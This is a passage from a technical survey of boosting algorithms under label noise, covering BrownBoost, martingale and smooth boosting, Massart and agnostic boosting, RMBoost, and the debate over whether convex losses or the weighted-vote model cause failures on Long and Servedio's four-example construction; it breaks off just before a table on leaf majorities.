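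*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* describes a shortcut in which training starts with a target error of zero. Whenever the clock stalls for a few rounds, or the computer fails to solve the two equations, the target goes up slightly and training continues from the same point. This method produced the good results on the benchmark and on natural data, so they didn't depend on knowing the noise rate. The method did less well at 30% noise, where the clean error on new examples was still 9% for BrownBoost and 12% for RobustBoost.

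### Giving up on the wrong examples

A booster can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one that most of its base classifiers get wrong. Both have large negative margins late in training, and BrownBoost gives up on both.

Suppose that 5% of the emails in a spam filter's training set are of an unusual kind, and that the rules that work for all other emails get them wrong. Someone then flips 10% of all the labels at random. A vote that ignores the unusual emails disagrees with 10% of the labels on the ordinary emails and with 90% of the labels on the unusual ones. Its noisy error is

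0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%.

With a target of 14%, BrownBoost could reach the end of its clock with this vote, having given up on an entire category of email. Whether it does depends on the base classifiers and the order in which it finds them. The target error doesn't prevent this outcome, and any target above the noise rate allows such a loss.

This may be why BrownBoost and RobustBoost fell behind on the larger clean Satimage set. No label errors had been added, so any examples they gave up on were mostly hard ones with correct labels. But the experiments don't test this explanation directly, and the two boosters did not fall behind AdaBoost in the same way on clean face images.

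Giving up also works only if the wrong labels are hard to fit. If an annotator mislabels every email from one sender, a base classifier that checks for that sender can fit all these errors at once. The mislabelled examples would then get positive margins, so the booster would not give up on them.

### What has been proved

Making the potential non-convex can destroy boosting's ability to turn any weak learner into a strong one. In *Potential Boosters?*, Duffy and Helmbold studied S-shaped potentials that stay fixed throughout training, including 1 − tanh(λz), which comes from an earlier method called DOOM II. They proved that gradient descent on such a potential does not always turn a weak learner into a strong one, even if all the labels are correct.

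These potentials reduce the weight of misclassified examples too quickly, so a weak learner can keep getting the same group of examples wrong without its weighted error rising above the limit. The final vote then misclassifies that group. LogitBoost's potential passes Duffy and Helmbold's test for boosting because the weight of a misclassified example never falls as its margin becomes more negative.

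Their proof doesn't cover potentials that change over time, and they name Freund's as an example. Hsu's proof shows that boost-by-majority is a true booster despite its S-shaped potential. It gives up on an example only when too few rounds remain, so a weak learner can't neglect a large group of examples early on without increasing its weighted error.

But Hsu's guarantee doesn't extend to noisy labels. It assumes that the weak learner keeps its advantage under every weighting of the training examples, which is possible only if some weighted vote fits every training label. No vote can do this if two identical examples have opposite labels, as in the four-example construction with noise.

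For BrownBoost and RobustBoost we can get a conditional guarantee from the target error. If training finishes with a target of ε, the noisy error on the training examples is at most about ε. With enough data, the formula for noisy error then limits the clean error to

(ε − η)/(1 − 2η).

For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.14, this is 5%, close to the 5.5% that Freund measured for RobustBoost with θ = 0.

The argument lacks a proof that training finishes when the target is slightly above the noise rate. Training doesn't always finish within a practical number of rounds. On the benchmark with 10% noise and a target of 12%, BrownBoost had reached only 0.30 on its clock, with a clean error of 14%, even though the majority vote would have easily met the target.

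A general proof for arbitrary label errors is unlikely, because it would give a fast way to find votes with close to the fewest possible disagreements with the labels, which is an NP-hard problem. This argument doesn't rule out a proof for random flips, which are an easier case.

Freund proved in 2001 that one way of approximating BrownBoost's equations runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A second way, based on the Newton–Raphson method, is much faster in practice but has no such proof. Neither result shows that BrownBoost tolerates random label noise. The 2009 and 2014 papers support that claim only with experiments, and Freund called in 2009 for more tests on real data.

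Kalai and Servedio's limit of 1 − η also applies to both boosters, because they treat the weak learner as a black box. RobustBoost's clean accuracy of 99.1% at 10% noise doesn't contradict that limit, because it comes from one benchmark.

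## Which boosters provably tolerate label noise?

The evidence that BrownBoost tolerates random label flips is experimental, but some other boosters have been proved to tolerate them. The earliest of these replace the single weighted vote with a branching program, in which each base classifier's output determines which base classifier classifies the example next.

### Martingale boosting

Long and Servedio (2005) introduced martingale boosting, which is easier to follow than the other boosters of this kind. It runs for T stages, where T is odd:

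1. All training examples start at position 0. The booster weights them so that the positive examples and the negative examples each hold half of the total weight, and the weak learner returns a base classifier.
2. Each example moves one step to the right if the base classifier outputs +1 and one step to the left if it outputs −1.
3. Examples at the same position now form a bin. The booster balances the weights within each bin and trains a separate base classifier for it. The examples then move again.
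4. After the last stage, the booster predicts +1 for every example to the right of 0 and −1 for every example to the left.

A new example takes the same kind of walk. Its prediction is the majority answer of the T base classifiers along its route, which can differ from one example to another. Examples that reach the same position by different routes share a bin, so stage t needs only t base classifiers, whereas a full decision tree would need 2^(t−1).

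If the base classifiers guessed at random, each example's walk would be a martingale, meaning that its position would on average stay the same from one step to the next. If instead the base classifier in every bin is right on at least a fraction ½ + γ of the positive examples and at least the same fraction of the negative ones, the positive examples drift to the right and the negative ones to the left.

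With γ = 0.2 and three stages, a positive example ends up on the left only if at least two of its three steps go the wrong way. At most 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6% of positive examples do so, which is also the bound for boost-by-majority after three rounds. In general, the share after T stages is at most e^(−2γ²T).

The balancing in steps 1 and 3 is essential. In a bin where 70% of examples are positive, a classifier that always predicts +1 is right 70% of the time, but it moves the negative examples in the wrong direction. Once both classes have equal weight, its error is exactly one half, so the weak learner has to return a more useful classifier.

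Even then, a base classifier can be much more accurate on one class than the other. One that classifies every positive example correctly but only 20% of the negative ones has a balanced error of 40%, yet it sends most of the negative examples to the right. The booster therefore has to even out the two error rates. It can do this by randomly changing 44% of the classifier's +1 answers to −1, which leaves it correct on about 56% of each class.

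Martingale boosting is simple, but it needs many more base classifiers than boost-by-majority. For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, boost-by-majority needs about 235. Martingale boosting needs about 235 stages, with one base classifier for each bin in each stage, or nearly 28,000 in total.

The 2005 version moves every example one step, however accurate the base classifier is. *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) removed this drawback by letting the step size vary, so that a better base classifier moves the examples further. The newer version also works with base classifiers that give graded outputs.

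### Why random flips do less damage

An example's route depends only on its description x, because the base classifiers sort it without using its label. A mislabelled example therefore follows the same route as correctly labelled examples with the same x. In the four-example set that defeats convex potential boosters, a noise rate of 10% leaves nine correctly labelled copies of the large-margin example for each mislabelled copy, and these copies stay together at every stage.

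When copies of the same example have different labels because of noise, AdaBoost increases the weight of the flipped copy as it decreases the weight of the correct ones. In martingale boosting, an example's weight depends only on its bin and its label's sign, so a flipped example has the same weight as every other example in its bin with that label, however many base classifiers have disagreed with it.

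Flips still make the weak learner's task harder. If a bin contains equally many examples of each class, a base classifier with a clean error of 40% has a noisy error of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 42%. Its advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, which is still positive but takes more data to detect.

Balancing the true classes in a bin gets harder as the bin becomes purer. The booster has access only to the noisy labels, so it has to give extra weight to the examples labelled with the rarer class, and a growing share of those are mislabelled members of the common class. The table shows the effect of weighting examples by label alone at 10% noise.

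| True share of the commoner class in the bin | Weight needed on examples labelled with the rarer class | Share of all weight that is mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 61% | 14% |
| 80% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, every example with nonzero weight has the same label, and that label is wrong half of the time, so it carries no information. The booster has to stop before it reaches this point and give the whole bin the label of its more common class. If the rarer class makes up about 10% of the bin, the prediction is wrong on about 10% of the bin's examples. This is why the guaranteed clean accuracy is close to 1 − η.

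Long and Servedio's guarantee assumes that the weak learner itself tolerates random label flips. The balancing also requires an estimate of the noise rate. Diochnos describes how to estimate an upper bound on that rate from a separate set of noisy examples.

Branching programs also need a lot of data, because each base classifier is trained only on the examples in its own bin. With 1,000 examples and 51 stages, each bin in the last stage would hold about 20 examples on average. Long and Servedio expect such boosters to suit problems with plentiful data and so many features that boosting full decision trees is impractical.

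### The 1 − η limit

Kalai and Servedio (2005) gave the first proof of this kind in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*. They modified an earlier booster by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester, which also grows a branching program. That booster splits each bin with a base classifier, then merges bins with similar proportions of positive examples to keep the program small. Martingale boosting is simpler because it merges bins by position, without comparing those proportions.

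Kalai and Servedio also proved that no efficient booster can guarantee a clean accuracy above 1 − η if it uses the weak learner as a black box. Such a booster controls which examples the weak learner receives but uses no information about how the weak learner works.

For example, suppose that 9% of the examples are positive and 10% of all labels are flipped. Positives that keep their label make up 0.09 × 0.9 = 8.1% of the data, and negatives flipped to positive make up 0.91 × 0.1 = 9.1%. A classifier that always answers −1 is therefore right on 53% of the examples labelled positive and 99% of those labelled negative. Its true error is at most 47%, no matter how the booster weights the two labels.

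A weak learner could therefore return the constant classifier every time and still meet its guarantee of doing better than guessing. The booster would learn nothing about which examples are positive, and its error would be 9%. The error approaches 10% as the share of positive examples approaches 10%.

The booster might instead identify the positive examples from their descriptions. The proof rules this out by constructing positive examples that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from the rest. This step assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

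One of the two ways around the limit is to give the booster unlimited time to guess which labels are wrong. Kalai and Servedio describe drawing a noisy data set and running a standard booster on every possible correction of its labels. But 1,000 examples have 2^1000 possible corrections, a number with 302 digits.

The other way to tolerate label noise is to require more of the weak learner. Kalai and Servedio define an "okay learner", which must return a base classifier whose covariance with the true labels is bounded away from zero. This rules out constant classifiers, whose covariance with the labels is always zero. With an okay learner, their booster can reach any accuracy below 100% despite random label flips.

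This extra requirement is mild if the booster can try every base classifier on a finite list. Random flips multiply each base classifier's covariance with the labels by 1 − 2η, so the same classifier still has the largest covariance. The requirement matters most when there are too many base classifiers to search and the weak learner can choose any of them.

Accuracy on the four-example set can only be a multiple of 25%, so even the weaker guarantee of nearly 1 − η is enough to beat a convex potential booster, which gets only two examples right. Long and Servedio point out that if η stays a fixed distance below one quarter, the guarantee is above 75%, so the adaptive martingale booster must get all four right. It does so within a number of stages proportional to 1/γ². For noise rates between one quarter and one half, the guarantee is still above 50%, so the booster gets at least three right.

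### Malicious noise and smooth boosting

All these guarantees assume random label flips. Under malicious noise, an adversary can place bad examples where the booster would give them the most weight.

Servedio's smooth boosting (2003) limits the damage from noisy labels by capping every example's share of the total weight. Before rescaling, each weight lies between 0 and 1, and every misclassified example has a weight of 1. Training stops once the average weight falls to the target error κ, so until then no example can weigh more than 1/κ times the average. When training stops, the vote misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the training examples.

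Suppose that κ = 0.1 and the adversary controls 0.5% of the examples. Each example's weight is capped at ten times the average, so the adversary's examples can hold at most 5% of the total weight. If the weak learner finds a base classifier with 40% error on the other examples, its error on all the examples is at most 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 43%. The weak learner still has an advantage of at least 0.07 over random guessing, so boosting can continue.

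By the same calculation, the advantage could vanish once the adversary controls about 1.7% of the examples, or about 0.2% if the honest advantage is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Smooth boosting therefore tolerates much less noise than Kearns and Li's limit, which is about 9.1% for a target error of 10%, but the noise it tolerates can be adversarial.

Long and Servedio point out that smooth boosting is compatible with the theorem about convex potentials because the noise rate it tolerates depends on γ. MadaBoost, which uses a similar cap, showed the same dependence on γ in the four-example thresholds.

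### Massart noise

Massart noise is between random label flips and fully adversarial noise. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as noise from an adversary who gains control of each label independently with probability η and then decides whether to flip it.

Under random noise, where every example has the same flip probability η, a booster can work out a bin's true class proportions from its noisy labels. It can't do so if the flip probability varies in an unknown way from example to example, even if it never exceeds η.

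In 2021, Ilias Diakonikolas, Russell Impagliazzo and several co-authors gave the first efficient booster for Massart noise. Its final classifier disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate arbitrarily close to η. They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient black-box booster can do better.

The guarantee can be weak, because η is the highest flip probability anywhere in the data. If 10% of the examples have a flip probability of 40% and the rest are labelled correctly, the best rule has a noisy error of 4%, while the guarantee allows 40%.

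Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for a more specific problem, in which the learner knows all the base classifiers and some weighted vote over them has a margin of γ. They measure the margin using the length of the voting-weight vector instead of the sum of the votes. Their algorithm, the Perspectron, has no weak learner, so it isn't a booster, but it is still relevant because it returns an ordinary weighted vote. It needs only on the order of 1/(γε)² examples to bring the noisy error down to η + ε.

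The Perspectron looks at one example at a time and changes the voting weights to move the example's score towards its label. The change is proportional to 2η if the vote already agrees with the label and to 2 − 2η if it doesn't. Take η = 0.1 and an example that the vote classifies correctly, with a label that is wrong 10% of the time. The average push is

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.

Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, and a booster gives each copy of an example a weight of 0.2 if its label agrees with the vote and 1.8 if it doesn't. When the vote gets an example right, the pushes from its correct and flipped copies cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, however large the score is. When the vote gets it wrong, the average push towards the true label is 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.6. So, on average, only the examples that the vote gets wrong change it. If an example's label is flipped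 less than 10% of the time, the average push on a correct prediction is slightly in the right direction.

This avoids the imbalance between correct and flipped copies that misleads convex potential boosters. The Perspectron also divides each change by the size of the example's score plus γ, so examples near the decision boundary get more weight.

Random flips are a special case of Massart noise, so the guarantee covers the four-example set. By the formula for noisy error, a noisy error of η + ε means a clean error of ε/(1 − 2η). At 10% noise, any ε below 0.2 keeps the clean error below 25%, so the vote must classify all four examples correctly.

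Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that efficient algorithms of this type can't lower their error from η to the average flip probability. This evidence comes from lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimates of averages. Most known learning methods, including the Perspectron, fit this description.

### Agnostic boosting

Agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about the labels. They may be noisy in any pattern, or no rule may predict them accurately. Since low error may then be impossible, the booster's error only has to be at most ε above that of the best classifier in some reference class.

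Both errors are measured against the labels in the data. With random flips, a classifier whose noisy error is within ε of the best still has a clean error of at most ε/(1 − 2η), provided the reference class contains a perfect rule. The guarantee is much weaker for systematic errors. If an annotator mislabels every email from one sender and the reference class includes a rule that does the same, the best classifier by this standard reproduces the annotator's mistake.

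The weak learner needs a new definition too, since it may be impossible to beat guessing on arbitrary labels. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, define it by correlation, which is 1 minus twice the error. The correlation of the weak learner's base classifier must be at least

γ₀ × (the correlation of the best reference classifier) − ε₀.

If the best reference classifier has an error of 10%, its correlation is 0.8. With γ₀ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.05, the base classifier must then have a correlation of at least 0.11, which is an error of at most 44.5%. If the best reference classifier has an error of 37.5% or more, the required correlation is zero or less, so a random guess is enough.

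This assumption is stronger than the usual one, and it explains how agnostic boosting can get past the 1 − η limit. In the example with 9% positive examples, the booster could give the two labels equal weight. The constant classifier's correlation is then zero, while the true rule's is still positive. If ε₀ is small enough, the constant classifier no longer satisfies the definition.

The 2025 algorithm in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* has three steps:

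1. It runs a version of AdaBoost on every possible relabelling of the training set. One of these relabellings matches the best reference classifier, and on that one AdaBoost works as it does on clean data.
2. It uses margins to filter the resulting votes down to a much smaller set that very probably still contains a good one.
3. It returns the vote with the lowest error on separate validation data.

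The first step is close to the exhaustive guessing that Kalai and Servedio described twenty years earlier, and it takes exponential time. The 2025 algorithm instead reduces the number of examples needed. For a fixed set of simple yes/no base classifiers, that number is on the order of 1/((γ₀ − ε₀)²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm also works with any weak learner for which γ₀ is larger than ε₀, while several earlier methods need ε₀ to shrink with the target ε.

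In the follow-up paper *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) credit the 2025 work with a proof that some problems require on the order of 1/(γ₀ε)² examples whatever the algorithm. If we take γ₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 and ignore constants, logarithms and the complexity of the base classifiers, the lower bound is 40,000 examples. Under the same assumptions, an efficient method by Ghai and Singh (2024) needs about 8 million, and one by Kalai and Kanade (2009) needs 1.6 billion.

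The 2026 algorithm still uses a near-optimal number of examples, and its running time is polynomial in that number if everything else stays fixed. That includes m₀, the number of examples the weak learner needs, which appears in the exponent of the bound. For n training examples, the bound on the number of calls to the weak learner is of order n^(m₀+3). With n = 1,000 and m₀ = 100, this is 10^309, which is larger than the number of possible relabellings, 2^1000 or about 10^301. For larger n the polynomial bound becomes the smaller of the two, but neither is practical. I read the result as settling a question about what is possible in principle.

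Agnostic boosting also can't remove the computational difficulty of learning from arbitrary labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that learning weighted votes in the agnostic setting is intractable under well-studied conjectures. An efficient agnostic booster would turn an efficient agnostic weak learner for such votes into an efficient strong learner, so no such weak learner exists if the conjectures are true.

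### RMBoost

RMBoost, which Mazuelas and Álvarez proposed in 2025, has a guarantee for every kind of label noise and runs fast enough to test on natural data. It minimises the worst-case error instead of choosing a potential.

RMBoost looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a set of distributions that are consistent with the training data. A distribution belongs to the set if, for every base classifier h, the average of y·h(x) under that distribution is within λ of its average over the training examples. By default, λ is 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

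This sounds hard to compute, but Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that it is the same as choosing the voting weights to minimise

½ − average margin + λ × (sum of the absolute voting weights),

with every score kept between −½ and ½. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. The score also has a meaning: ½ plus the score is the probability with which the minimax classifier predicts +1. In practice RMBoost predicts the more likely label, which at most doubles the error.

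Apart from the constant and the λ term, RMBoost's objective is the unhinged loss, but its constraint is different. Van Rooyen and colleagues limited the length of the voting-weight vector in their main method, while RMBoost limits every score. A mislabelled example therefore can't have a huge negative margin, and a few easy examples can't dominate the average with huge positive ones.

Random flips multiply the average margin of every vote by 1 − 2η. With enough data, λ becomes negligible and the best voting weights are the same with and without noise. For other kinds of noise, Mazuelas and Álvarez compare RMBoost with an ideal version of itself, trained on unlimited clean data. Its error exceeds that of the ideal version by at most

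(2 × share of wrong labels + λ + sampling error) × distance,

plus a term for solving the linear program inexactly. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of voting weights. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the distance is 1, the wrong labels add at most 10 percentage points to the error of the minimax classifier, even if an adversary chose them.

Comparing RMBoost with its own ideal version doesn't show how good that version is. A second bound compares RMBoost with the best possible classifier, but it is useful only if some weighted vote gives nearly every example a score that has the right sign and is close to ½ or −½.

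The ideal version of RMBoost fails on Long and Servedio's 21-feature benchmark. It limits the scores of the large-margin examples, so its voting weights can't add up to more than ½. The first 11 features correlate much more strongly with the true labels than the last 10 do, so RMBoost gets the highest average margin by putting all of this weight on the first 11. Since 6 of those 11 are wrong on every penalizer, any vote that uses only them misclassifies at least 6/11 of the penalizers, for a clean error of at least 27%. This happens even with clean labels and unlimited data, so RMBoost, like the unhinged loss, is robust here without being accurate. It therefore isn't noise-tolerant in Long and Servedio's sense, which requires an accuracy close to 90% at 10% noise.

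It does better on natural data. The table shows average errors on the eight small data sets that Mazuelas and Álvarez used. The last three columns give the average increase over the error with clean labels, in percentage points. In the "confident" columns, the examples with flipped labels are those that a reference booster had classified most confidently.

| Booster | Error, clean labels | Error, 10% random | Increase, 20% random | Increase, 10% confident | Increase, 20% confident |
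|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 8.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 7.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| BrownBoost | 19.9% | 22.4% | 6.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| XGBoost, quadratic penalty | 21.4% | 23.3% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 |

RMBoost has the lowest average error both with clean labels and with 10% of them flipped. AdaBoost has a better average rank on clean data, because RMBoost did worse than most of the other boosters on Titanic and German credit. The error of XGBoost with a quadratic penalty rises least under noise in every column, though it starts higher. The paper's numbers for RMBoost at 20% random noise are slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives an increase in error of 4.1 points but the errors on the individual data sets imply 5.4. Both figures are well below AdaBoost's increase.

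The advantage is smaller on the three larger data sets. With 20% random flips, RMBoost's error is one to two points lower than AdaBoost's on each. On the Higgs data with 20% confident flips, all nine boosters in the study have an error between 48% and 50%, which is little better than guessing.

RMBoost is also slower than AdaBoost, because it solves a linear program in every round and the program grows with the training set. Mazuelas and Álvarez call this its main limitation. For the larger data sets, which contained between half a million and 11 million examples, they trained on samples of 5,000.

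### What each guarantee costs

In the table, noisy error means disagreement with labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels.

| Method | Noise tolerated | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Servedio's branching program | Random flips, any η below ½ | Clean accuracy close to 1 − η | A noise-tolerant weak learner; plentiful data |
| The same with an okay learner | Random flips, any η below ½ | Clean accuracy close to 100% | A weak learner that never falls back on a constant answer |
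| Martingale boosting | Random flips, any η below ½ | Clean accuracy close to 1 − η | As in the first row, plus a separate base classifier for every bin |
| Smooth boosting | Malicious noise at a low rate | Error close to the target | The tolerable rate shrinks with γ and with the target error |
| Massart booster of 2021 | Massart noise | Noisy error close to η | η is the highest flip probability, even if most labels are reliable |
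| Perspectron | Massart noise | Noisy error close to η | A known list of base classifiers and a vote with a margin |
| Agnostic boosting | Any | Noisy error close to the best in a reference class | A stronger weak learner; many more examples or an impractical running time |
| RMBoost | Any label noise | Error close to its own error with clean labels, if few labels are wrong or the flips are random | Can be inaccurate even with clean labels; a linear program in every round |

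## Is convexity to blame, or the weighted vote?

Branching programs can tolerate random label flips that defeat AdaBoost, which raises the question of what in AdaBoost is responsible. The title of Long and Servedio's paper suggests it is the convex potential. Reid and Williamson (2009) were less sure, writing in *Composite Binary Losses* that robustness to noise might depend on the loss function, the algorithm or both.

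Mansour and colleagues blame the weighted vote. More generally, they blame the model class, the set of functions a learning algorithm can choose from, rather than the losses or the algorithms.

### A loss that should have found the right answer

Their argument starts from a puzzle about losses that estimate probabilities. Suppose a model predicts a probability p that an example's label is +1. The log loss is −ln p if the label is +1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is −1. If the label is +1 in 90% of cases, the expected loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.47 for 99%. The true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and a loss with this property is called proper.

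We can convert a booster's score F into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The log loss then becomes ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is LogitBoost's potential. Mansour and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every proper loss that treats the two classes alike turns into a convex potential in the same way, apart from a constant. The theorem therefore applies to all these losses.

In the four-example construction every true label is +1, so with 10% noise each example has a positive label with probability 90%. The expected value of a proper loss is lowest when the prediction for each example is that 90%. Since 90% is above one half, this prediction gives the right label for all four examples, but the weighted vote that minimises the loss gets two of them wrong.

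### The scores that a weighted vote can't reach

For each example taken separately, the expected value of a proper loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. This helps only if the model can produce the right prediction on every example at once.

With AdaBoost's potential and 10% noise, the ideal score for each example is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, which gives an expected penalty of 0.6. If all four examples had this score, the total expected penalty would be 2.4 and every prediction would be right.

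For a vote over the two coordinates to do this, its weights would have to satisfy three equations:

- α₁ = 1.10 for the large-margin example;
- γ(α₁ − α₂) = 1.10 for the penalizers;
- γ(α₁ + 5α₂) = 1.10 for the puller.

The last two equations both hold only if α₂ = 0 and α₁ = 1.10/γ, which is about 15.8 for γ ≈ 0.0696. The first equation requires α₁ = 1.10, so no choice of weights satisfies every equation. The best compromise has a total penalty of 3.31. The table shows the scores from this compromise, converted into probabilities with 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), the appropriate formula for this potential.

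| Example | Score at the minimum | Estimated probability of a positive label | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1.321 | 93% | 90% |
| Each penalizer | −0.006 | 49.7% | 90% |
| Puller | 0.584 | 76% | 90% |

The vote's estimate is close to the truth for the large-margin example but far too low for the other three, and its estimates for the penalizers are just below one half.

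A decision tree has no such conflict, because it can set the score in each leaf separately. Since every label in these four examples is positive, a single leaf with a score of 1.10 is ideal for all of them. If we replace half of each example's weight with a negative mirror image, as we did earlier, one split is enough. The tree tests whether the first coordinate is positive and assigns a score of 1.10 if it is and −1.10 if it isn't.

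### Changing either one is enough

The table shows the clean accuracy on the mirrored data for each combination of objective and model, with unlimited data and 10% noise.

| What the learner minimises | Vote over the two coordinates | Tree with one split |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost's potential | 50% | 100% |
| Number of errors | 100% | 100% |

The failure needs both the convex potential and the restricted model. The theorem's title gives only part of the explanation, as does the later paper's conclusion about the model class.

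"The weighted vote" is also too broad a description of the second ingredient, because the trouble comes from a weighted vote over too few base classifiers, or over the wrong ones. Suppose we add a third base classifier that outputs only the sign of the first coordinate. A vote that gives it a weight of 1.10 and the other two a weight of zero assigns every example its ideal score.

Mansour and colleagues are more careful in their full argument than in their abstract. They write that blaming the model alone would also go too far, and they point instead to "parameterisation", the way we choose to write down a loss, model or algorithm. For example, the log loss is convex in the score under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, but another conversion could make it non-convex without changing the penalty for any predicted probability. They also concede that people who want to keep a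 linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up convexity.

This choice matters in practice because the combination in the theorem is common. Mazuelas and Álvarez describe boosting methods as combining base classifiers linearly, often by minimising the average of a convex potential.

### How ModaBoost works

To show that boosting itself isn't at fault, Mansour and colleagues designed ModaBoost (short for "model-adaptive boosting"), which can build several kinds of model with the same procedure. In each round it does the following:

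1. Choose a region of the space of examples.
2. Give the weak learner the weighted examples in that region and receive a base classifier h.
3. As in AdaBoost, choose the voting weight α so that, after the update, h has no weighted correlation with the labels (here, those in the region).
4. Add α·h(x) to the score of every example in the region, leave the other scores alone, and recompute the weights.

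An example's weight is the gap between its label and the estimated probability. A positive example with an estimate of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2, and a negative one with the same estimate has a weight of 0.8. With the log loss, these are LogitBoost's weights.

The choice of region determines the model. If the region is always the whole space, ModaBoost builds a weighted vote and fails on the four examples like any other convex potential booster. If the region is one leaf of a growing tree, ModaBoost builds a decision tree. Merging several leaves into one region gives a branching program. ModaBoost also has a version for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples.

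The tree's resistance to noise follows from the score that ModaBoost gives each leaf. If a share p of the labels in a leaf is positive, the leaf's estimated probability is p. Random flips at rate η change this share to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is on the same side of one half as p. A leaf with 70% positive examples has 66% positive labels at 10% noise and 54% at 40% noise, so its prediction stays the same. Mansour and colleagues prove this for every noise rate below one half and every proper loss that treats the classes alike.

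Their result compares the leaves of a given tree with and without noise, so it doesn't address whether noise changes which splits the booster chooses. With the squared loss and unlimited data, the choice of splits stays the same. A leaf's squared loss is p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², and label flips multiply p − ½ by 1 − 2η. The gain from every possible split therefore shrinks by the same factor, (1 − 2η)², and the best split remains the best. With the log loss, the ranking of splits can change.

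Mathematically, the tree is still a weighted vote. Mansour and colleagues note that we can treat each h as a base classifier that outputs zero outside its region. ModaBoost then minimises a convex potential over a weighted vote, as Long and Servedio's boosters do, but it has many more base classifiers to choose from. The two results are compatible despite their titles because Long and Servedio found one set of base classifiers for which convex potential boosters fail, and ModaBoost can use a different set.

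### The price in rounds

ModaBoost also has a general training guarantee. If the weak learner always finds a base classifier with a weighted correlation of at least γ in the chosen region, the share of training examples with a margin below any chosen level eventually falls below any chosen ε. The number of rounds the proof requires depends heavily on the model.

For a weighted vote, the bound B on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(ε²γ²). For a decision tree the bound is e^B, because each new split affects only one leaf. If B is 20, the bound for a tree is about 485 million rounds. A branching program can reduce this to about 400 by merging leaves. These are worst-case bounds, and practical trees need far fewer splits, but they are a reason to prefer a weighted vote.

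The guarantee doesn't cover the kind of label noise in the theorem, because the weak learner can't keep its advantage when identical examples have opposite labels. The evidence that trees tolerate noise comes from the separate argument about the leaves.

### The experiments

In experiments, ModaBoost's weighted votes failed on the noisy four-example data once γ was small enough. Mansour and colleagues also ran ModaBoost with trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The trees recovered the true probability after one round, and the nearest-neighbour classifiers did so after three, one for each distinct position.

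This agrees with the theory, but it is an easy test for the trees. Their first round fits a constant score, which is perfect here because all the true labels are positive. A weighted vote with a constant base classifier would have succeeded too. The mirrored data would be a fairer test, since a constant is useless there and the tree has to find a split.

Like the theorem, the experiments use the exact noisy distribution, so they can't show how well the models would do on new examples. Mansour and colleagues say they leave this question aside.

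### Losses that treat the classes differently

Some losses penalise one kind of mistake more than the other, which makes sense when, say, missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. Such an asymmetric loss isn't a function of the margin alone, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover it.

Mansour and colleagues extended the theorem to these losses. For every asymmetric proper loss that meets their conditions and every noise rate below one half, they found a version of the four-example data on which the best weighted vote is right at most half the time. They had to let the puller's position vary with the loss, while Long and Servedio always put it at (γ, 5γ). Rotating the data defeats early stopping here too, and they thank Long for this argument.

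The best vote can even be wrong on three of the four examples, because an asymmetric loss can assign a score of zero to a probability other than one half. Suppose a score of zero stands for a 70% probability of a positive label. At 40% noise, each example has a positive label with probability 60%, so its ideal score is negative even though its true label is +1.

A tree would do even worse here, because it would give all four examples their ideal score and get them all wrong. The result for trees excludes this case by requiring, among other things, a noise rate below 30% for such a loss. The errors come from using the sign of the score as the prediction. If we instead predict +1 whenever the estimated probability is above one half, the tree gets all four right.

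### What Long and Servedio had already said

Long and Servedio had already linked the failure to the weighted vote in the introduction to their 2010 paper. They explain that they use linear votes to force a choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones. They add that if the booster could use any function, it could give all errors the same small penalty. The ideal scores above do this, since they give every flipped copy a penalty of e^1.10, or about 3.

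Long and Servedio's definition of a convex potential booster includes the weighted vote, and their abstract mentions branching-program boosters that tolerate random noise, like Kalai and Servedio's. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge these points. They add a proof that the standard method of reweighting examples to lower a convex loss also works on Long and Servedio's four examples, once it can build a richer model.

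Mansour and colleagues' complaint is fairer when applied to the later literature. They quote dozens of papers that cite the theorem, and many of the quotations state flatly that convex losses or boosting can't handle noise, without mentioning the model. They credit only Schapire with pointing out that the base classifiers may not be rich enough, although their list includes a similar remark from a paper by Mukherjee and Schapire.

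### What a richer model costs

A leaf still predicts correctly under random label flips if it contains enough examples for the true label to remain in the majority, but real leaves often contain only a few. The table gives the probability that the flips reverse the majority in a leaf whose examples all have the same true label.

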